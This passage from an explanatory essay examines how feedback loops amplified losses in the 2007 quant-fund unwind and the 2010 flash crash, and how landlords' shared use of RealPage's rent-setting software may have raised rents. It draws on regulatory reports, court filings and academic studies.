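| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The last column adds up to a loss of only 1.7 percent for the week. But a fund that halved its positions before Friday would have earned only half the rebound and finished about 13.6 percent down. Much of the lasting losses came from cutting positions before prices recovered, as a lender or a risk limit would have required.

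Real funds lost a lot. Khandani and Lo cite *Wall Street Journal* reports that a key fund at Renaissance Technologies was down 8.7 percent for the month by about 9 August. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18 percent by 8 August, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital had lost about 20 percent. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 percent in a week.

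Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would practically never happen. Khandani and Lo conclude that the risk estimates were wrong because they were based on past prices and didn't account for many funds with the same positions closing them at once.

### The unwind hypothesis and its rivals

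Khandani and Lo's explanation, the unwind hypothesis, is that one hurried sale set off others. They think the first seller was probably raising cash or reducing debt after losses on mortgage investments elsewhere in the same firm.

The rebound is their main evidence. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices should have stayed down, whereas the effect of a hurried sale should fade once the seller has finished. The S&P 500 also rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary stock funds were unlikely to be the ones selling out. The losses were worst where quantitative funds would most likely trade. Over the three bad days, the daily strategy lost about 9 percent in some groups of medium-sized companies. It lost about 3.5 percent among the largest tenth, where such strategies earned little, and made money among the smallest, where large funds can't easily trade.

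A fund could have had excellent models, written entirely by its own staff, and still have lost heavily because its positions overlapped with a seller's. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a hypothetical example in which several large funds buy stocks with odd identification numbers and short those with even ones. The rule is worthless as a forecast, but if one of these funds closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money, and so does anyone else who owns a lot of odd-numbered stocks.

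Khandani and Lo repeatedly warn that their evidence is indirect, and the strategies they simulated were much simpler than those of real funds. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have seen the wider picture.

The daily strategy loses money whenever prices keep moving in one direction, whatever the reason, so its losses alone do not prove an unwind. A sudden rebound can also happen without one. The same strategy made 6.59 percent on 1 September 1998, more than on 10 August 2007, in a period when Khandani and Lo see no sign of distress among funds of this kind. In September 2007 their ranked portfolios also dropped and then recovered within days, after the US central bank cut interest rates. The size of the rebound is therefore weaker evidence of an unwind than its timing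 and the pattern of losses across stocks.

A common signal could explain some of the July drift. Cheap stocks often belong to companies in financial trouble, and investors had good reason to avoid these as credit markets worsened. Khandani and Lo reply that trading was unusually heavy in stocks at both ends of their rankings, as it would be if funds were closing long and short positions. This makes an unwind more likely, though worried investors who sold cheap stocks and bought safer ones could have produced part of this pattern.

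Credit news is a simpler explanation for Thursday's fall in the wider market. The French bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments, and central banks were putting cash into money markets. Khandani and Lo suspect that stock funds cutting their risk also contributed. But the credit news doesn't easily explain the losses on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the wider market rose.

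The first sale may also have been voluntary. Several managers could have decided in early August to borrow less as a precaution, without realising how many others held the same stocks. Whether the sale was forced or voluntary made little difference to the funds that lost money afterwards, and Khandani and Lo say that an outsider can't tell which it was.

The withdrawal of market makers is the least certain part of the account. Trading in most of the ranked stocks was no more intense on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week, yet losses were far larger, which suggests a shortage of buyers. But the sharpest new jump in the estimated effect of trades on prices came only on Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal. Trading in stocks with strong price momentum also surged on Wednesday, so heavier selling in that group could explain some of the losses.

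### Measuring crowding from outside

An investor who wants to avoid a crowded strategy needs to know how much money is already in it. Funds keep their positions secret, so researchers have looked for signs of crowding in public data.

One sign of similar holdings is unusual trading in the stocks that a popular strategy would pick. In early August 2007, the five rankings together explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading activity between stocks. They continued to explain more than 5 percent for the last three months of the sample, a level they had never reached before July. This measure is fairly direct, but it picks up funds entering or leaving their positions, so it may miss a thousand funds that hold the same stocks without trading.

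Khandani and Lo compared the returns of 13 hedge-fund indexes. The correlation between multi-strategy funds and emerging-market funds rose from 7 percent in 1994–2000 to 52 percent in 2001–2007. The increase could mean that a loss in one market had become more likely to force sales in another. It could also mean that both groups had bought more of the same ordinary assets, such as large US stocks. Khandani and Lo lacked the data to separate the two explanations.

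A third method is to look for price changes that tend to continue from one period to the next, which can be a sign that a position has become hard to sell. The hedge fund Amaranth Advisors collapsed in September 2006 after reportedly building a huge position in natural gas. In one of its alleged trades, the correlation between one day's price change and the next became statistically significant on 18 April 2006 and stayed well above that threshold until August. That would have given almost five months' warning. But Khandani and Lo chose this case knowing how it ended, and the correlation had nearly crossed the same threshold the previous autumn.

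The method, applied to the monthly returns of stock-picking hedge funds, showed that liquidity had been getting worse since 2000. An investor who left the strategy at the first sign of this would have missed years of profits. Goldman Sachs's asset management arm concluded after the losses that there had been no obvious early warning. Measures like these can show that a strategy is becoming more fragile, but on this evidence they are poor at predicting when it will fail.

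### What the mechanism needs

In both years, the investors who suffered had overlapping positions. In 1987 the overlap was almost complete, because insured investors owned broad portfolios of US stocks and sold futures on the same index. In 2007 it was partial, and losses varied widely from fund to fund. The contents of the portfolios matter more here than how anyone chose them. Replacing one fund's software with an independent program would protect the fund only if the new program bought different stocks.

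Something must also force investors to sell after a loss. In 1987 portfolio insurance did this by formula, and in 2007 lenders, risk limits and nervous managers did it. An investor with no debts and no such limit can wait. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, positions that the daily strategy opened on 8 August lost 4 percent in a day but were up 8.2 percent after five days. The same overlap in holdings would have been much less dangerous if more of the money had belonged to investors who could wait.

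The market must then be too thin to absorb the sales. US stocks were among the easiest assets in the world to trade in both years, which probably encouraged investors to take positions they could not all exit at once. Liquidity also falls during the sale because arbitrageurs and market makers protect themselves, and this drop raises the feedback gain g.

Finally, investors must be unable to see how many others would sell at the same time, or they would presumably hold less. This condition is weaker than the other three. In 1987 some traders understood very well what the insurers had to sell, and sold ahead of them. Khandani and Lo also point out that a fund which borrows less while its rivals don't will report lower returns and may lose its clients. Funds may therefore keep their leverage even if they all know the strategy is crowded. Miller thought buyers might have come forward sooner if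 insurers had announced their sales in advance. Information about the crowd helps when it reaches people who are free to buy, but it can make matters worse if most of those who receive it want to sell first.

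## Feedback through price and volume in the flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 lasted little more than half an hour. It began with one large seller, unlike the crash of 1987. Waddell & Reed, a US mutual fund company, used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its stock holdings against further losses.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Researchers have since disputed parts of it, but its timeline is still the best place to start.

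### The crash minute by minute

Traders were nervous well before the crash, mostly about Greek government debt. According to the joint report, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon.

The program started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, selling 9 percent of the previous minute's volume regardless of price or time. Earlier that year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs whose trades were based on price and time as well as volume. On 6 May, the program took about 20 minutes.

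At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, and so did investors who meant to keep them. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the matching stocks or SPY, a fund that holds the stocks in the S&P 500. As in 1987, this passed some of the selling on to the stock market.

At about 2:41 the price began to fall steeply. High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them in competition with the program. The E-mini lost about 3 percent in four minutes.

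Just after 2:45 the high-frequency traders were trading mostly with one another. In 14 seconds they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. During those 14 seconds, the market as a whole traded that many contracts about every quarter of a second.

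The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, then paused trading for five seconds. Its Stop Logic rule requires a pause when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened at 2:45:33 with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

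The price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop, even though the program kept selling during the recovery.

### How trading volume sped up the sale

The program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb. That is normally sensible, because a sale of 900 contracts is easier to absorb when others are trading 10,000 than when they are trading 1,000. But volume also rises when the same contracts pass quickly between traders.

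If ten firms will each hold at most 300 contracts, and only briefly, together they can take 3,000 contracts from a seller. Once they are full, they can keep selling to one another, and every sale adds to the recorded volume, but the group can't take any more contracts from the seller. A program that sells faster when volume rises would then speed up, although it ought to slow down.

The strength of this loop depends on how many times each contract changes hands. Suppose each one changes hands five times, counting the program's own sale, before reaching someone who keeps it. An extra 100 contracts of volume make the program sell 9 more in the next minute, and those 9 create 45 contracts of new volume. The feedback gain g, with volume as the shared state, is therefore 0.45. If each contract changed hands only once, g would be 0.09 and the loop would have little effect. If each changed hands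 about 11 times, g would reach 1 and volume would keep growing until something interrupted the loop.

The joint report says that the program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. But this loop cannot explain the whole fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six or seven minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. So fast selling was not enough to push the price down when there were plenty of buyers.

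The order was also not enormous by the market's usual standards, at about 3 percent of an average day's volume earlier that week. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* argues that an order's size should be judged against a market's pace of trading instead of clock time, and that by this measure the imbalance of 2010 was large enough to have caused a crash. The same order spread over five hours would probably have attracted little attention.

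### Why some shares traded at one cent

Many individual shares traded at their worst prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50.

The joint report traces this to firms that normally stood ready to buy. Many had set their trading systems to pause automatically when prices moved beyond a certain limit, so that a person could check what was happening before the firm lost more money. When prices fell across the market, many of these systems paused at around the same time.

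The people who then had to decide whether to restart had good reasons to hesitate. The prices might have come from faulty data. The exchanges might later cancel some trades, so a firm that had bought shares and resold them could lose the purchase and still owe the shares to its buyer. Some traders feared that a disaster had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading at wider margins or in smaller amounts, while others stopped altogether.

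Sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from ordinary investors that the earlier fall had triggered. The usual buyers had gone, so some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent. Market makers posted these quotes to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price, and never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

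However, more than 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The extreme prices occurred where buyers had almost completely disappeared.

### What the account records reveal

Kirilenko and colleagues published a revised version of their study in 2017. It compares how more than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash and on the three days before it.

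Their figures make clear how small the intermediaries' capacity was next to the sale.

| | E-mini contracts |
|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's whole order | 75,000 |
| Sold by its program before the pause | about 35,000 |
| Long-term investors' net sales while the price fell | about 34,000 |
| Most that high-frequency traders and market makers held together | under 6,000 |
| High-frequency traders' sales shortly before the pause | about 2,000 |

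"Long-term investors" here means accounts that ended the day having bought much more than they sold, or the reverse. Their net sales during the fall were about as large as the program's sales. The rest of the group therefore bought about as much as it sold, which is evidence against a general rush to sell. Most of the 34,000 contracts went to accounts that probably belonged to arbitrageurs, who were selling stocks at the same time.

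The high-frequency traders' holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether these traders reacted to prices differently during the crash. For each second, they related the change in the group's holdings to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. Only one of these relationships differed detectably from normal while the price was falling on 6 May. Tested together, the relationships showed no significant change, but the other market makers' response did change.

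This doesn't rule out that high-frequency traders made the fall worse. Suppose a trader sells ten contracts whenever the price falls by one tick, the smallest possible step. That response may do little harm on a day when prices move up and down by a few ticks. On 6 May the E-mini fell by more than 200 ticks with few reversals, so the same response would have produced a long run of sales.

The high-frequency traders tended to sell just before prices fell. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34 percent of the selling that filled waiting buy orders, but 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped. They behaved much the same way on the day of the crash. Selling early is profitable for a fast trader, but it also uses up the last buy orders at each price.

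Trade records have a more serious gap, because they leave out orders that nobody accepted. If a firm cancels a bid for 500 contracts, the bid does not appear in the records. The study is therefore good evidence that high-frequency traders did not start dumping unusual quantities of contracts, but much weaker evidence on whether they, or anyone else, stopped offering to buy.

### Disputes over the cause

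Arbitrageurs normally help large sellers reach buyers in other markets. For example, an arbitrageur can buy E-minis from a seller in Chicago and sell SPY to buyers in New York. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that if arbitrageurs stop, a large seller has only the local buyers left.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) proposes that this happened on 6 May. Menkveld and Yueshen had Waddell & Reed's own trading data, and they date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, one minute before the pause. At the widest gap, someone could have bought E-minis for over 1 percent less than buyers were offering for SPY. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), Yueshen estimates that the disruption cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

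The E-mini had already been falling steeply for about three minutes by 2:44:27, so broken arbitrage did not start the fall. It could well have worsened the last minute of the fall, when the price dropped 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, used the full record of orders to show that, until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to E-mini price changes within 7 or 8 milliseconds, about as fast as the cables allowed. The connection between the markets still worked when the arbitrage failed. They suspect that arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. An arbitrageur who keeps buying in Chicago and selling in New York has little overall risk but builds up a large position in each place, and the firm that guarantees the trades limits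 the size of those positions. Arbitrageurs can reverse these trades quickly in a market that moves both ways, but on 6 May the price moved one way for too long.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argue in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that market makers had reason to leave the market hours before the crash. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and very one-sided trading can be a sign of this. The paper's measure is the average imbalance across blocks of equal trading volume. For instance, a block of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 sales and 3,000 purchases has an imbalance of 40 percent. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash.

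If market makers did infer bad news from other people's trading, their retreat would be the closest thing to copying that day. But VPIN is a doubtful measure. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that it peaked after the crash and mostly tracked how heavily people were trading. It therefore does little to distinguish worried market makers from a busy market.

**Fake orders.** The best-known rival explanation concerns Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. In April 2015 the CFTC charged him with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel (CFTC, 2015). His program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved. The orders were very unlikely to trade, but they looked to other traders like heavy selling to come.

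Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and admitted the regulator's allegations. His layered orders on the day of the crash were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had spent four months in a London jail and that a judge later added a year of home detention.

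His admission establishes that he broke the law and that his orders added to the imbalance, but not how much they contributed to the crash. He cancelled them at 2:40 Eastern time, about a minute before the steep fall. They might already have scared buyers away by then, though similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May had not led to a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect by estimating, over 34 trading days, how much the price moved in the five seconds after sell orders appeared at the distances Sarao used. For 2,400 contracts, his typical amount, they estimated a fall of about 0.01 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), whereas the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. The estimate was statistically significant only when they included the day of the crash, which could happen if Sarao was very active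 on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

An average over mostly ordinary days could still miss an unusual reaction in a fragile market. Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some programs watched distant orders and withdrew because of them. Even so, the large sale in a thin market explains the main facts without Sarao's orders, which don't explain them on their own.

The effect of the five-second pause is also disputed. The joint report credits it with giving buyers time to return, and the price did turn at almost exactly that moment. But Aldrich and colleagues point out that normal links between the E-mini and SPY did not return until about 2:55. They also found that public reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the system began to label these reports as late. Traders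 might have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. This explanation is preliminary. The pause may have been necessary but not sufficient, and a single crash cannot show which of two events a few seconds apart brought traders back.

### Was it herding?

The selling that began the crash came from one firm with one program, so it was not herding. The high-frequency traders acted in common when they sold about 2,000 extra contracts, but that was only about 6 percent of what the program sold before the pause.

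The case for herding is much stronger on the buying side, where firms that did not know one another's plans stopped bidding, or bid for smaller amounts, in the same few minutes. This kind of herding is easy to overlook because a firm that withdraws may not trade at all.

There is little sign that these firms shared software. Their systems differed, but many had similar safety rules, such as a limit on holdings or a pause after a large price move. Twenty market makers with different programs provide much less protection than their number suggests if they all stop trading after the same fall in price. On an ordinary day their differences are useful, and nobody would notice the rule they share.

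The firms all watched the same price, and their trades changed it. When the price crossed a firm's limit, the firm withdrew. With fewer buyers, the next sale pushed the price down further, which could take it past the limits of more tolerant firms. Copying probably played some part, since the traders who feared an unknown disaster were inferring something from others' behaviour, but the automatic pauses did not depend on any such inference.

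Each pause was also defensible. A firm that sees a price fall by half in a minute can't tell at once whether it has found a bargain or an error, and the law did not require high-frequency traders in the E-mini to keep buying. The trouble came from many firms pausing at once. A firm could contribute to the fall this way even if it held nothing, whereas the forced sellers in 2007 could hurt one another only if they had similar holdings.

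### Flash events after 2010

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 16 basis points and then recovered. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, a 2015 joint staff report by US regulators and the Treasury, found no single cause. No order played the role that Waddell & Reed's had in 2010. Trading was very heavy, but the orders waiting in the market had shrunk, as in 2010. A flash event can therefore happen without a large seller, although its cause is then much harder to identify.

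The British pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar early on 7 October 2016, Asian time, and quickly regained much of the loss. *The Sterling 'Flash Event' of 7 October 2016* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017) attributes the fall to several causes, including the hour, when few experienced traders were at work. Automatic pauses in pound futures trading in Chicago may have worsened the fall. Some firms used the futures price to set their own prices in other markets, and they withdrew when it stopped updating. A pause in the main market came just before the recovery in 2010, but the 2016 pauses seem to have helped remove buyers from other markets, so it is unsafe to assume that a halt always calms trading.

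### What made a small sale dangerous

The crash depended on selling that did not slow down when prices fell, which Waddell & Reed's program provided. A price limit would have stopped the program well before the worst moments, but would have left part of the order unsold. The program's use of volume was less essential, because selling a fixed 3,000 contracts a minute could also have used up the intermediaries' capacity. Still, following volume made the crash worse by hiding the shortage of real buyers.

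Speed mattered more, because most of the investors willing to own US stocks at 5 percent below the morning's price weren't watching the market second by second. There were plenty of them, as the recovery showed, and the intermediaries' job was to hold contracts until they arrived. But the intermediaries had room for fewer than 6,000 contracts, enough to absorb the program's sales for a few minutes at its average pace, and only if nobody else was selling. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of a crash likewise depends on how many fast traders are taking up orders compared with slower traders who judge what the asset is worth.

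Finally, the remaining buyers had to have similar reasons to leave, and their similar limits made them leave suddenly. If some had limits on their holdings, others on their losses and others none, they would have left gradually as the price fell, and bids from those who stayed could have slowed the fall. This is also the hardest condition to check beforehand, because firms keep their limits private and displayed orders show only who is willing to buy now, not who would still be buying after a 3 percent fall.

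## Competing landlords using one pricing vendor

US landlords who compete for the same tenants have often run the same pricing program, whereas the firms that stopped buying in May 2010 ran different programs with similar safety rules. RealPage sells three rent-setting products: YieldStar, its newer version, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a rival vendor in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) calculate from RealPage's figures that these products covered about 4.2 million homes in 2023. That is about a tenth of all US rentals and a fifth of those in buildings with at least five units.

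The fullest public account of the software is the amended complaint that the Justice Department and several states filed in January 2025, reprinted in the Federal Register (2025). The complaint draws on RealPage's internal documents and landlords' testimony, but it presents only the government's side, and RealPage settled before the claims were tested at trial.

### From lease records to a recommended rent

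According to the complaint, landlords gave RealPage private records of each lease, including the advertised rent, the rent the tenant agreed to pay after discounts, and the length of the lease. RealPage also received renewal terms, which landlords don't advertise, and data on people who had visited or applied. One of its sales representatives said it had data on more than 16 million homes. Only about 3 million of these were in buildings that used AIRM or YieldStar, but landlords who bought RealPage's management or benchmarking software agreed to share their records too. RealPage also called landlords more than 50,000 times a month to ask about rents and vacancies.

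Three or four times a year, RealPage trained AIRM's supply and demand models on the pooled records, then applied what the models had learned to AIRM clients across the country.

Every night, AIRM calculated a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building. It picked peers (nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents) and used their leases to find the lowest and highest rents in the local market. It also forecast how many apartments would be empty and how many people would apply. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, AIRM recommended a new rent. It could also recommend a new rent when leasing was on track but the peers' rents had changed.

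The software calculated how large the change should be by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, based partly on what had happened at its peers. Suppose a building needs ten new leases and can expect twelve at $1,800, ten at $1,850 and eight at $1,900. The software can recommend $1,850, whereas a manager without the data might stop at $1,810 for fear of losing tenants. RealPage told one client during training that the estimate could mean "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

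The last step turned the floor plan's rent into a price for each apartment, start date and lease length. If too many leases would end in the same month of the following year, the software raised the price of a lease ending then, so that fewer apartments would become vacant at once. This adjustment could raise a price but never lower it. Under a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the adjustment accounted for when competitors' leases would end, even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

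LRO's users instead typed in competitors' rents each week, which they had found on public websites or sometimes learned from the competitors themselves.

### Accepting a rise and resisting a cut

Each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rents, keep the previous day's rents, or enter different ones. The manager could accept all the recommendations in one step, but had to give a written business reason for each floor plan to reject them. If a RealPage adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss.

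Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations. By default, this feature approved changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, though landlords could change the limits or switch it off. With partial acceptance, a landlord with a daily limit of 4 percent would get a 4 percent increase when the software recommended 5 percent. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to switch the feature on with limits of zero, after which the advisers only had to persuade them to widen the limits.

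Several rules made AIRM and YieldStar more likely to recommend raising rents than cutting them. Neither would recommend a rent below the lowest in the local market, although both could recommend one above the highest. Another rule, the "governor", held rents up when demand weakened. Suppose a floor plan had recently rented for an average of $2,000. If the model calculated that $2,040 would bring in more revenue than the day before, it recommended $2,040. If the best available rent was $1,950 but would bring in less revenue than the day before, it recommended $2,000 anyway.

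When a building seemed unable to reach its target occupancy, a rule called revenue protection lowered the target instead of the rent. When a floor plan reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent among its peers, even if some apartments were empty.

Revenue protection may have an innocent explanation. A landlord who can rent out ten apartments at $1,500 or eight at $1,900 earns slightly more from the eight, and might choose that without considering competitors. But a RealPage data scientist explained that the rule stopped the model from making cuts it would otherwise have made. The governor is harder to explain this way, because it kept rents at a level the model had calculated was too high for the day.

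### Four sources of similar rents

Pooled data gives every landlord a better idea of demand. This alone would make rents more alike, but not necessarily higher, since landlords who learn early that demand is falling can cut rents early. Better information can still hurt tenants if landlords learn from it that they can safely raise rents more.

A common objective is more worrying, because software can aim for the highest profit for each building or for all its users together. Suppose a building has 100 tenants paying $1,500. If it charges $1,600 it loses 8 of them, and its monthly income falls by $2,800. But if 3 of those 8 move into empty $1,500 apartments in another building that uses the same software, that building gains $4,500. A program that maximises each building's own income would reject the increase, while one that maximises their joint income would recommend it. (The example ignores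 running costs.)

Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear which of these RealPage's software did. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute sums up the government's case as accusing RealPage of acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager". The one-way rules described in the complaint could have had a similar effect even if nobody had told the program to maximise joint profit.

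Landlords using the same software get similar recommendations because the same models and rules process every client's data. If a building had too little history of its own, the software used records from a similar building. It did this at more than 80 percent of one large landlord's properties. Two competitors whose estimates relied on the same buildings' records would get similar estimates of demand, with the same mistakes. The pooled data encouraged this monoculture, as landlords said they chose RealPage for its data. RealPage had 80 percent of the market for such software, according to its internal documents.

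A shared mistake could make rents too low as easily as too high, but the software's rules favored increases. Increases at some buildings led the software to recommend increases at their peers, while the lowest rent in the area soon limited any decreases. If every landlord in an area had followed the recommendations, the lowest rent there could hardly have fallen.

Finally, the effect on rents depended on how often landlords accepted the recommendations, which the parties dispute. Multifamily Dive reports that the District of Columbia's attorney general said landlords accepted more than 90 percent, while RealPage said they accepted less than half of those for new leases. The rate depends largely on what counts as accepting. According to the complaint, landlords' final rents were within 1 percent of the recommendation 40 to 50 percent of the time, within 2.5 percent nearly 60 percent of the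 time, and within 5 percent more than 85 percent of the time.

The widest of these measures is weak evidence that the software influenced managers. Most daily changes are probably small, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often be within 5 percent of the recommendation.

Landlords could also align their rents without software. The government alleges that in 2018 a manager at the landlord Willow Bridge asked a counterpart at its competitor Greystar for Greystar's automatic acceptance settings and received them. In 2020, according to the complaint, managers at competing firms emailed each other details of their renewal increases. Such exchanges would be traditional coordination, and they make the software's own effect harder to isolate.

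### What happened to rents

One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25 percent within eleven months of adopting YieldStar. A single case cannot show whether the software or a strong market made the increase possible. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore collected yearly rents and occupancy rates in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted which software, and when.

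When the economy is strong, faster pricing and coordinated pricing both raise rents and leave more apartments empty, so they look the same. In a recession, a landlord who reacts quickly cuts rents sooner, whereas coordinating landlords keep them high. Calder-Wang and Kim found that from 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less and had fewer vacancies than similar buildings without it. During the later recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. The software therefore made rents respond faster, which benefited tenants in the recession.

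Calder-Wang and Kim next compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments. Strong demand could explain the higher rents but not the empty apartments. Nearby buildings that used the other vendor's software made no detectable difference. Higher costs in some neighbourhoods could still have produced the pattern, so they went on to model how renters choose between apartments.

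The model covers ten cities from 2009 to 2019. In the model, a typical building loses about 3.3 percent of its demand if it alone raises rents by 1 percent. If all the buildings in the data raise rents by 1 percent, they lose only about 1.3 percent. Calder-Wang and Kim used such estimates to calculate how far rents would exceed costs if each landlord maximised its own profit, and how far they would exceed costs if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Before the 2017 merger, the joint-profit assumption fitted the data better for YieldStar's users and, separately, for LRO's. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups, and their result for the merged company was inconclusive.

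The two kinds of pricing differed by an average of $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim put the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments is only about $1.26 billion a year.

Calder-Wang and Kim provide the best available evidence that sharing a vendor raised rents, but it is indirect. They had no access to the algorithms. They use "coordination" to mean only that rents looked as if landlords were maximising joint profit, and they don't claim to have detected an agreement. Their test shows only which of two models fits better, and both could be wrong.

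The result for LRO is hard to explain by pooled private records, because LRO's users mostly entered competitors' rents themselves, yet their rents also fitted the joint-profit model. A common set of rules may have been enough, or users of each product may have talked to one another. YieldStar and LRO had separate user meetings, which could explain coordination within each group but not between them. However, the meetings the government describes in most detail took place after 2019.

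Pooled information could also change rents without any coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell the two effects apart in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Their method asks which rents shared information alone could explain, whatever the pattern of sharing.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* put the average cost to tenants in buildings with the software at $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and the total at $3.8 billion in 2023. The council assumed that landlords coordinated, then used figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study to calculate the cost, so its estimate is not independent evidence of coordination.

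The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives those figures. If one building alone raises its rent by 1 percent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 percent, but if all buildings do so, total demand falls by only 1.93 percent. For a group of software users, the council used a number between these two, depending on the group's market share. In standard theory, the most profitable gap between rent and cost, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by this number. If a quarter of apartments were in one coordinating group, the number would be about 4.1, and rents would be about 5 percent higher than if each building priced independently.

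The council said its total was probably a lower bound, because landlords without the software can charge more when their competitors do. But the estimate would be too high if landlords often ignored the recommendations, or if the software did not optimize for joint profit.

Even $25 may seem small for a cartel. One reason is that tenants can leave. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, 79 percent of households that leave a building in the data move to a rental outside the data, so the other buildings in the data gain little. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article for PYMNTS that landlords also have less to gain from coordinating when most apartments are full, because a building cannot take many of the tenants its competitors drive away.

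RealPage rejects the claim that its software harms tenants. Before the company had seen the council's analysis, a spokeswoman told Axios (2024) that the administration should stop "scapegoating" legal technology for failures of housing policy. In a statement reported by Inman (2024), the company said that its software recommends rent cuts as well as rises and never tells landlords to hold back vacant apartments. It added that its customers' vacancy rate was well below the national average, but gave no figure. Calder-Wang and Kim's findings for the recession support part of this defence, but their findings for the recovery count against it, because buildings using the software then had more vacancies than similar buildings without it.

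### A harm with no crash

The losses of 2007 showed up within days, and those of 2010 within minutes. Landlords had used rent-setting software since the early 2000s, but tenants began to sue only in late 2022, after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. A tenant who overpays by $25 cannot know what the rent would otherwise have been, and rents also rise because of housing shortages, higher costs and growing cities.

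Unlike in August 2007, there was no rebound to study either. Rents that are slightly too high can stay that way for years, so researchers need a model to estimate what rents would have been without the software. Estimates of harm therefore differ widely, even when they are based on the same study.

### Settlements and new laws

The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The table compares the software as described in the complaint with the settlement terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The last two rows also draw on a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

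| | In the complaint | Under the settlement |
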